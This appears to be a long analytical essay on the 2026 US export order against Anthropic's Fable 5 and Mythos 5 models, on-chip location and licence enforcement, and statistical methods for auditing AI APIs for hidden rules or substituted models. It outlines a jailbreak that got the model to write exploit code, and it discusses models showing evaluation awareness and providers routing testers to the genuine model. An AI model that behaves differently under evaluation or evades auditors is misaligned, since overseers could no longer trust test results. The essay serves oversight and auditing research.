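On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason, according to the Bloomberg story republished in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

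The order covered foreign visitors in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including people the order didn't cover. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

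Anthropic did have some warning, if officials' accounts are right. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites anonymous officials who said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the White House on Thursday that people could get round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the administration had asked it for feedback. Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, in calls that Anthropic's customers knew nothing about.

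The official explanations came later and differed somewhat. On 14 June David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. According to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), he said the controls were meant to force the company to do so. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns.

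In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department. Lutnick's letter cited a regulation about foreign military intelligence. These differences would have mattered in an appeal. Anthropic could respond to a charge of recklessness by cooperating, and to a complaint about a jailbreak by fixing the jailbreak, but it could do little about a general judgement that the model was too dangerous for foreigners.

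### What Anthropic disputed and what it agreed to

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that if the government made every company withdraw models over findings like this, nearly all new releases would stop.

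On 30 June Anthropic gave a fuller account, saying that Amazon's researchers had found the method and that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic said that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere. An outsider would need Amazon's report to repeat the test.

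Lutnick had begun to relax the order on 26 June. In a second letter, he let Anthropic give Mythos to its foreign employees and to organisations on a list called Annex A. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which also reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported.

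The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that Anthropic made three commitments in exchange: to search for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. In its own post, Anthropic also promises officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research.

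Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. A programmer whose debugging question went to Opus 4.8 that July would have seen a notice about a safeguard, but would have been unlikely to guess that a letter from the Commerce Department was part of the reason.

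Bloomberg published the 12 June letter four days after it was sent, but the evidence behind it is still not public. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked who had done the technical evaluations, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would lead it to restore access. Kessler testified that there had been no review by other departments and that none was required. Neither his reported answers nor the letters set a standard that another developer could use to predict when it would be treated the same way.

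No court ruled on the order either. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As in Mekić's case against X, Legion got what it wanted before a judge decided whether it was entitled to it.

### Is an answer an export?

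The order might have failed in court. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* starts from the regulation Lutnick cited, which covers military intelligence users from only some countries, including Russia and China. But his order applied to foreigners from every country, and he didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

The essay also questions whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology or its source code. A Fable user gets a reply to her question but never sees the weights, and BIS has said in the past that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as a release.

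The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory can distill a model from its answers alone. But in a similar case, export regulations don't count sharing the version of a program that a computer runs with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the legal basis was new and uncertain.

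BIS avoided this problem in its November rule, which requires exporters to get a licence for the chips in a data centre instead of treating each rented hour as an export. It also removed the category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. If officials want to restrict another model like Fable, they will have no published entry for it, so a private letter will again be the easiest tool.

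### Acting first and explaining later

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the case for the order. If officials believe a jailbreak could give foreign attackers a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to stop access immediately and debate the technical merits later. A public rule with a comment period would take months, and a detailed explanation might teach attackers the method. Software also spreads faster than chips, which have to be physically shipped.

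This is a good argument for the first few days, but it doesn't explain why the order had no end date or why Anthropic received no written reasons. Anthropic had already seen a demonstration of the jailbreak and outlined it that same evening, so omitting the reasons from the letter protected very little. Lutnick could have acted just as fast with an order that expired after two weeks unless he gave the company his reasons and someone outside the department reviewed them.

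Officials can also use the threat of another letter. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. When a member of the House committee asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". Although participation is voluntary under the order, a developer that stays out therefore has reason to fear losing its foreign customers overnight.

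Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than through rules that apply equally to everyone. Some Republicans also questioned the agency's approach. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

### Building the limit into the chip

A licence requirement works only if companies obey it, whether it comes in a letter or a published rule. Smugglers ignore it, so engineers and lawmakers have looked for ways to make the chip itself enforce the limit.

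One is to check where a chip is by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, and in optical fibre it covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, of which the chip needs at least *p* to compute the signature, and *v* is the signal's speed, then the chip's distance *d* from the server is at most

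*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *p*)/2.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's signed reply after 6 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign it. The chip must be within 500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 27 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves much less, because the chip could be in China or on a congested line in Kuala Lumpur. Passing the messages through other machines wouldn't help a smuggler, since delays can only make a chip look further away. To make the chip appear to be in Singapore, he would have to extract its secret key and put it in a computer there, which the chip's designers can make difficult but perhaps not impossible.

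A location check also can't enforce the November rule, because a chip in Japan replies just as quickly whether a Japanese or a Chinese company is renting it.

An on-chip licence would give more control. The manufacturer or a government would issue a signed digital file that lets one chip run for, say, 90 days or a fixed number of operations. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, would check the signature and the chip's serial number and count down the remaining time or operations. Without a new licence, the chip would slow down or stop. Whoever issues the licences could cut off a customer by not renewing hers, and she might not know whether she had broken a rule, lost her connection or run into a software fault.

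Chips could also report large workloads. If 10,000 chips each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 30 days, they would do about 10²⁵ operations in total, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Firmware could count the operations and the traffic between chips, then send a signed total to a regulator. But Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that such thresholds miss a growing part of what makes a model capable. A developer can train a smaller model and let it reason for longer or try many answers each time someone uses it. Ansari estimates that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in one design may require only 10²⁴ in another that does more work per answer. The total alone also would not show what the chips were doing, because a weather model can use as many operations as a training run.

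In May 2025 members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export, starting six months after it became law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than where it was supposed to be. The November 2026 rule instead requires exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate their customers.

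In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was developing optional software for data-centre operators that can estimate where their chips are, partly from how long messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said that the software only reads information and can't disable a chip, and that it would publish the code that runs on customers' machines. The software may help an honest operator prove that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler won't install it.

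China objected to tracking features in chips before any rule required them. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for such features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and argued that building them in would help hackers. The Chinese government has a commercial reason to raise these doubts, since they help its own chipmakers. But a buyer in any country would have trouble telling a chip that only reports its location from one that somebody abroad can switch off.

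### Who could audit a rule in firmware?

A buyer can test whether a chip works today, but she usually can't read its firmware, which the manufacturer can change with an update. A limit that applies only in certain places or after a certain date might never show up in her tests.

The laboratories that check chips bound for China could help audit firmware, since they already examine shipments for BIS. They would also need the firmware's source code and a way to confirm that the chip runs the code they reviewed. If they published a fingerprint of each approved version, buyers could compare it with their own chips and notice an unannounced update. But the January conditions require laboratories with headquarters in the United States, and a Chinese buyer has little reason to trust their firmware audits. Ansari notes that countries acting together could set up shared certification bodies that no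 single country can create alone. Agreeing on who should inspect the chips may be hard for governments that disagree about who should have them.

Even a perfect audit of the code would miss some decisions. With on-chip licences, the firmware might contain only the instruction to stop when the licence runs out. Officials or company staff would decide whether to renew it, using a server somewhere else. If an agency privately told the manufacturer to stop renewing one customer's licences, the code on every chip would stay the same. An auditor would also need the issuer's records, showing the date of each refusal, the reason for it and who ordered it.

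## How can outsiders detect a rule that nobody has published?

Most outsiders have only black-box access to an AI system, meaning they can just send requests and read the answers. Suppose a researcher sends the pharmacy chain's assistant the same 40 questions about children's medicines every month. The assistant refuses 16 in March and 24 in April. Noticing this difference is the first of four steps towards finding a hidden rule.

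Next she has to rule out chance, because a model may answer a question one day and refuse it the next. Eight extra refusals out of 40 could be luck, but 80 extra out of 400 almost certainly aren't. She then has to rule out innocent causes. The provider may have moved the model to different chips, compressed it to save memory, or updated it for reasons unrelated to medicine. Finally, she has to change the questions until she knows what makes the assistant refuse.

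To identify an unpublished rule, an outsider has to find what triggers it. A company can dismiss a report that its assistant refuses more often than it did in March, but it has to confirm, deny or defend a specific finding, such as that the assistant refuses any question that mentions a child's weight. Most published methods don't identify triggers, because their designers wanted to know whether a company had changed or swapped a model, not why it refuses a question.

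### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct method is to send pairs of prompts that differ in a single feature. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes a test in which the security company gave DeepSeek-R1 programming tasks and added details that had nothing to do with the code, such as a customer in Tibet. These details should not have affected the code's security unless the model was biased.

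TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that the team ran 50 tasks with 121 combinations of trigger words, five times each, for a total of 30,250 tests. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the model wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases without trigger words and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet.

Running fifty tasks five times each gives 250 programs per combination, so 27.2 per cent is 68 programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Chance alone would produce 68 or more about once in a thousand tries. But with 121 combinations, the probability that at least one would get that high by chance is around 11 per cent, so the Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The finding is more convincing because mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure,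 and chance results would probably have been scattered across unrelated subjects.

Paired requests can also expose a dishonest reseller. Many customers reach models through a relay, a reseller that passes requests on to the provider, and pay more for answers that involve more reasoning. The relay can secretly ask the provider for less reasoning than the customer paid for. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, send the relay the same problem twice in random order, once at the level the customer paid for and once at a lower level. They use problems whose answers a program can check. If the relay treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one.

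They keep score with an imaginary bettor who starts with one dollar and stakes a share *f* of her money on the expensive answer each time. After *n* pairs she has

*W* = (1 + *f X*₁)(1 + *f X*₂) … (1 + *f Xₙ*),

where *X* is 1 if the expensive answer was better, −1 if it was worse and 0 for a tie. Against a cheating relay this is a fair game, and a fair game turns one dollar into 20 with a probability of at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. An auditor can therefore stop as soon as the bettor is rich enough and certify the relay. The quickest certification took 14 requests, or seven pairs. A cheating relay would win seven in a row only once in 128 tries.

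Six of the seven commercial relays that Zhang and colleagues audited failed on at least one model. A failure doesn't prove cheating, because each relay is presumed to be cheating unless its answers show otherwise. The test also couldn't certify seven of the 27 models in the study, presumably because extra reasoning didn't improve their answers enough. In a controlled trial, though, every honest service passed and only 3.7 per cent of the dishonest ones did.

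### Changing the account

A rule may depend on who is asking. A researcher can detect such a rule by sending the same requests from test accounts that differ in only one feature. The Twitter study did a simple version of this when it used another account to look for banned users.

Matching accounts takes a lot of work. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), the researchers routed their accounts through a service with 100 residential internet addresses, and set each account's language, time zone and location data to match the US location of its address. Otherwise, a difference between two accounts might have come from a mismatched setting, such as the wrong time zone.

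AI agents can now run many such accounts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model plays an invented person with a gender, age, city, race, education and one of nine political types. This makes it easy to imitate many kinds of users, but two of these invented people usually differ in several ways. If an elderly conservative in Tulsa and a young progressive in Seattle get different results, the researcher can't tell from that pair whether age, place or politics was responsible. The researcher needs pairs that differ in only one respect, or enough accounts to average out the other differences.

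For a chatbot, she could compare the answers given to an ordinary account and a verified one, with a second ordinary account as a control. Any difference between the two ordinary accounts shows how much the answers vary without a rule. But if the company checks licences, she would have to find a real pharmacist willing to help with the verified account.

### Asking the same questions again

Repeating a question over time is cheap if the researcher needs only a tiny answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. If *a*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in an earlier period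 and *b*ᵢ is the average in a later one, the difference over *k* tokens is

*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*aₖ* − *bₖ*|)/*k*.

A permutation test checks whether the statistic *S* is too large to be due to chance. It shuffles the readings between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an *S* at least as large. The test can detect a single step of extra training. Checking a service every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

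For more than four months, the researchers tracked 189 endpoints (each one provider's service for one model). They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might have expected stability. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI wouldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. So the researchers had noticed differences and largely ruled out chance, but couldn't learn more from outside.

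The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return log probabilities. It has the most trouble detecting LoRA, the common version of one of the methods Anthropic listed for its hidden safeguard. In one small model, a single step of LoRA training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training. In any case, sending the letter "x" would not have triggered a safeguard that acted only on requests about AI development.

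A later method needs only the text of the answer. It uses short inputs for which two tokens are practically tied as the most probable reply. With the model's randomness set to its minimum, most inputs always get the same first token, but the reply to these inputs varies between the two. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that it always returns the same token. Suppose a researcher sends each of five such inputs three times. If the ties are intact, the chance of three identical replies is 1/4 for each input, and (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, for all five. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight.

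A decline in a model's answers can have an innocent cause. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, affecting 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. A user who noticed the decline and blamed a secret policy would have been wrong about the cause.

### Comparing with a reference model

Repeated questions can't reveal a restriction that was there from the start. For that, a researcher needs a reference model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the basic approach, which later tests have refined. They collect answers to the same prompts from an API and from a trusted copy, and count the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. If the answers come from the same model, an API answer should resemble a reference answer as much as two reference answers resemble each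 other. Their measure is

*D* = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the API) − 2 × (average match between them).

If the averages are 20, 20 and 15, *D* is 10. *D* should be close to zero for identical models, and shuffling again shows how far from zero it can be by chance. With ten answers to each of about 25 prompts, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4 per cent.

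In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's models differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed; the paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company. The researchers have published their code, so others can repeat the test.

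The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) needs only one API answer per prompt. The auditor also runs the reference model and has it answer each prompt, say, 100 times. To score each of the 101 answers, the auditor takes the logarithm of each token's rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens and averages these over the answer. An answer made entirely of first choices scores zero, and less likely tokens raise the score.

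The rank of the API's answer is the share of reference answers with a lower score. With *m* reference answers, it is

*r* = (number with a lower score + *U* × number with the same score)/*m*,

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API's answer scores higher than 41 of 100 reference answers and ties with none, *r* is 0.41. When the two models are the same, the API's answer is just one more draw from the same pile, so it is equally likely to land anywhere and the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

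To measure how evenly, the researchers sort the ranks of all *n* prompts from lowest to highest and compute

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²,

where *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the rank in place *i* after sorting. With ten prompts, perfectly spread ranks would be 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The table works through two invented services.

| Place after sorting | Even spread | Ranks for service A | Squared gap | Ranks for service B | Squared gap |
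|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.41 | 0.1296 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.0016 | 0.55 | 0.1600 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.0009 | 0.62 | 0.1369 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.0016 | 0.70 | 0.1225 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.0049 | 0.78 | 0.1089 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.0009 | 0.83 | 0.0784 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.0025 | 0.88 | 0.0529 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.0064 | 0.93 | 0.0324 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.96 | 0.0121 |
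| 10 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.0004 | 0.99 | 0.0016 |
| Sum | | | 0.0218 | | 0.8353 |

Adding 1/120, or 0.0083, gives ω² = 0.030 for service A and 0.844 for service B. With ten prompts, identical models score above about 0.45 only 5 per cent of the time. Service A therefore passes, but B almost certainly isn't serving the reference model as the researcher runs it. B's answers are too surprising, since nine of the ten landed in the upper half.

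Zhu and colleagues use 100 prompts for their test. They simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to an altered model, and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden system prompts meant to switch off safety training. This is encouraging for detecting hidden instructions, though these prompts changed the model's behaviour drastically. For models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the average was 0.39 to 0.64, and for 8 bits it was at most 0.13. The low power at 8 bits could matter, because an 8-bit version of Perplexity's model had gone back to refusing political questions.

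### Honest services that look different

Tests of this kind can flag trivial differences. When Zhu and colleagues tried Gao's method on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, it flagged the service every time because each answer was missing a space at the start, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the method flagged the service only 21 per cent of the time.

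Honest providers also choose different settings. They may make a model more or less random, discourage it from repeating itself, or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting these changes. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for such choices. They reason that a setting shifts all of a model's answers a little, while a cheaper model that answers one request in ten produces a few very strange answers.

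For each answer they compute

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ)/√(Σσₜ²).

Here *s*ₜ measures how surprising the token at position *t* is to the claimed model, *H*ₜ is the average surprise expected there, and σₜ² is its variance. They then find the level of randomness at which the *z* scores of all the answers sum closest to zero, which accounts for most of the effect of the provider's settings. Finally, they count the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit on that count, they run the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 honest settings and base the limit on the setting that produces the most such answers.

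In one set of trials, API-TAIL flagged a provider if at least eight of 200 answers looked strange. If a provider secretly sends 10 per cent of requests to another model, about 20 of the 200 answers come from that other model. With 200 requests, API-TAIL caught such a provider at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. With 400 requests, it did so at least 70 per cent of the time in 14 of the 16. The researchers simulated these dishonest providers by mixing answers from two models. They also tested 26 real endpoints that they had classed as honest based on documentation and a short check. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each, within their limit of 10 per cent.

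API-TAIL nearly always missed one substitute, the previous version of the claimed model, as served by its own developer. On long answers, it detected this substitute at most 7 per cent of the time, even when the substitute supplied a quarter of those answers. The substitute's answers were probably not strange enough to detect. API-TAIL might also miss a company replacing a model with a slightly more restricted version.

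The researchers set aside a service that openly adds its own system prompt, which API-TAIL flagged in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. This is a false alarm for a customer checking that she is getting the right model, but an overseer looking for hidden rules would want to find such a difference. The overseer therefore has to decide which differences are acceptable before choosing a test, because a test that allows for every default system prompt will also miss a rule written in one.

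The rank-based test and API-TAIL need weights that the researcher can run, which excludes Claude, GPT and Gemini. Gao's test needs only text, so for those models the researcher can take the reference answers from the developer's official API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the official API as the reference, but it asks only for simple random choices, such as a number or a colour from a list, because each model strongly favours certain answers, and these differ between models. Five questions asked 50 times each separated nearly all of the 240 pairs formed from 16 models, for less than five cents an audit. But the test was also sensitive to settings, and DeepSeek's model almost never passed as itself when the researchers added instructions such as one to answer in lowercase.

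| Test | What the researcher compares the answers with | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy, or the API's own earlier answers | The copy is right and runs with the same settings |
| Zhu and colleagues | A copy on her own machine that shows its token probabilities | The same, though small differences in formatting matter less |
| Mei and colleagues | The claimed model's probabilities, computed on her own machine | Her list of honest settings covers what providers really do |
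| Miao and colleagues | Answers from the developer's official API | The developer serves the genuine model there |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same service's answers to cheaper requests | More reasoning makes the answers noticeably better |

The official API is a poor reference for an overseer who suspects the developer. If someone had compared a reseller's Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic's own in June, both would have had the hidden safeguard, so the two services would have matched. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao's test on unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test doesn't certify an honest service, because it covers only the questions the researchers asked.

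### Finding the trigger

Suppose the researcher has established that the pharmacy assistant refuses more often than the reference model, and that settings don't explain the difference. She suspects that mentions of medicines or children's weights trigger the refusals, so she writes four kinds of questions and sends 200 of each.

| | Mentions a child's weight | Doesn't mention a weight |
|---|---|---|
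| Asks about a medicine | 180 refusals | 30 refusals |
| Asks about something else | 170 refusals | 4 refusals |

Mentioning a child's weight affects refusals far more than mentioning medicine does. Parents who ask which car seat suits a 15-kilo child are also refused, which nobody would have guessed from a policy on medical advice. A tester who asked only about medicine would have reported an unexpectedly strict rule on doses and missed the larger effect of weight.

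She should now write down her guess and test it on new questions, such as ones about life jackets or sledges. Someone who tries 20 ideas on the same data will on average find one that looks significant at the 5 per cent level by luck, and new questions are a good protection against that. For a long prompt, she can remove half the text, see whether the refusal persists, and keep halving whichever part is responsible. If a single sentence out of 64 causes the refusal, she will find it in six rounds.

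These tests work only on triggers that somebody has thought of. Rager and colleagues' search for forbidden topics helps because its candidates come from the model's own output. User complaints are another good source of candidates.

Even a well-tested trigger doesn't show that anybody intended the rule. CrowdStrike found a trigger in DeepSeek's model, but Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike as saying that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike thought it more plausible that training in the Chinese Communist Party's values had taught the model to associate certain words with something bad, and that this had affected its code. A researcher can report what the system does and ask its developer why.

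### Evidence that needs no testing

Sometimes the rule is written down and outsiders only have to read it, as happened with Anthropic's hidden safeguard. Zhang and colleagues note that some services state in their documentation that they treat the two highest levels of reasoning effort as "high", so a customer could learn this without sending a request. Such statements are strong evidence that a rule exists, because companies have little reason to invent embarrassing ones, but the lack of a statement is very weak evidence that no rule exists. In 2024 only two of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues tested had disclosed optimisations that alter a model's answers. One of them, Together AI, said that it compressed models and still passed every test, while Perplexity had disclosed nothing and failed them all.

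Outsiders can also save dated copies of a policy and use a program to mark every difference between them. Deletions deserve the most attention, since companies seldom announce them. This method reliably shows when the wording changed, but the system may not have changed with it, as with OpenAI's clause on medical advice.

Outsiders can learn more by using documents and tests together. Chauvin and colleagues detected eight changes with tied tokens, and Together AI's public changelog explained one of them. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The test showed that the announced change had taken effect, and the changelog gave the cause, which the test couldn't identify. An entry from six days earlier may explain two more changes, which happened at other companies. The researchers report no public explanation for the other five.

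Leaks are the best source for rules that an organisation keeps internal, and no outside test would have revealed the scale of Facebook's cross-check programme. But the leaker chooses what to copy, outsiders may struggle to confirm that a document is genuine, and managers may have dropped the rule since the document was written. A leaked rule is more trustworthy once the company confirms it or someone tests the system and finds that it follows the rule.

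Individual claims in securities filings and sworn court statements are more reliable, because the people who sign them can face penalties for lying. But these documents reveal few rules, because companies seldom disclose a rule this way unless large sums or a lawsuit are involved, as with Nvidia's letters and Anthropic's military contract.

User reports arrive fastest but are the least reliable about causes. Users were right that something had changed when Grok brought up South Africa, but accusations that Claude sabotages research spread just as easily on much thinner evidence. The number of complaints mostly measures how many people are paying attention, so it is more useful for choosing what to test than for judging whether the complaints are true. A report is far more useful if it includes the exact prompt, date, account type and full answer, because someone else can then send the same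 prompt 200 times.

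## When do outside tests fail, and what does inside access add?

A researcher can send a suspicious prompt 200 times, but first she has to find one. The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic, by the estimate that Willison (2026) quoted. Suppose she draws *n* prompts at random from ordinary traffic, so that each has a 0.0003 chance of setting off the safeguard. The chance that at least one of them does is

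1 − 0.9997^*n*.

This reaches 95 per cent at about 10,000 prompts. By then, the safeguard would have weakened three of her answers on average, and nothing would mark them.

She would do much better to guess the subject. Suppose she suspects that Fable holds back on training software, and she writes tasks in that field that a program can mark. An unrestricted Fable would solve 80 per cent of them and a restricted one 70 per cent. To tell two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, she needs roughly

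*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

tasks for each version. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives her an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference. For 80 and 70 per cent, the formula gives about 290 tasks per version. For a milder restriction that lowers the rate only to 75 per cent, it gives about 1,090.

She can't just compare averages over ordinary traffic. Even if the safeguard made Fable fail every task it touched, the overall success rate would fall only from 80 to 79.976 per cent. By the same formula, she would need about 44 million answers from each version to detect that drop.

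A university could afford to run 290 tasks, but it probably couldn't get the second version of Fable. Without that version, a score of 70 per cent is ambiguous, which is why critics worried about benchmarking Fable. A researcher could compare Fable with the older Opus 4.8, but a restricted Fable might still beat Opus, so the comparison could miss the restriction.

### Rules for some customers and not others

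These calculations assume that the question determines whether the safeguard triggers. If it triggers only for listed accounts, and hers isn't listed, no number of prompts will trigger it.

Anthropic expected the effects to fall on fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The figure may be low only because few organisations ask about frontier development. But if a company restricted 0.1 per cent of its customers by name, a researcher who recruited customers at random would need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of including a restricted one. She would then have to persuade that customer, possibly a secretive AI laboratory, to run her tests.

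Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies can route some users differently, or change routing at certain times of day. Personalisation and memory add harmless variation, so a company can give an innocent explanation for almost any difference between two accounts.

A provider can also recognise the tester. Zhu and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider can spot unusual test prompts and send them to the genuine model while ordinary customers get the cheaper one. Volkswagen did something similar with software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions during tests. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed their test to work with prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, though this helps less if the provider knows which accounts belong to researchers.

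Even if the provider treats everyone alike, the model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Anthropic found significant rates of this evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable, and the model didn't always mention it in its written reasoning. A chatbot that declines 190 of 200 neatly written test questions about doses may decline fewer from a tired parent who misspells paracetamol. Outsiders can only make their questions more realistic, but Anthropic can look for evaluation awareness in the model's internal signals and suppress those signals to see whether the behaviour changes.

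### Permission to test

Researchers who get all this right can still lose their accounts, because their tests may violate rules against reverse engineering or look like distillation. A researcher who is banned mid-study can't repeat her questions on the next version of the model. Even if the company never bans anyone, a doctoral student whose thesis depends on access has good reason to choose a safer topic.

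Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create safe harbours that protect people who do safety research or auditing in good faith and follow established good practice. They add that the protection shouldn't create cases where someone is harmed and nobody is liable. A safe harbour would probably need to cover loss of account access as well as lawsuits, because researchers who lose their accounts may be unable to continue their work even if nobody sues them.

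Somebody also has to decide who counts as a researcher, since people who want to misuse a model can claim to be testing it. If the company decides, it can turn away its critics. If researchers have to register their accounts with the company, it can treat those accounts better than others. An independent body could instead keep the list of test accounts and reveal an account only when the company is about to close it.

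### Finding what a model was trained to hide

Inside access can mean access to weights, internal signals, training data, logs or staff. Most experiments have covered only the first three.

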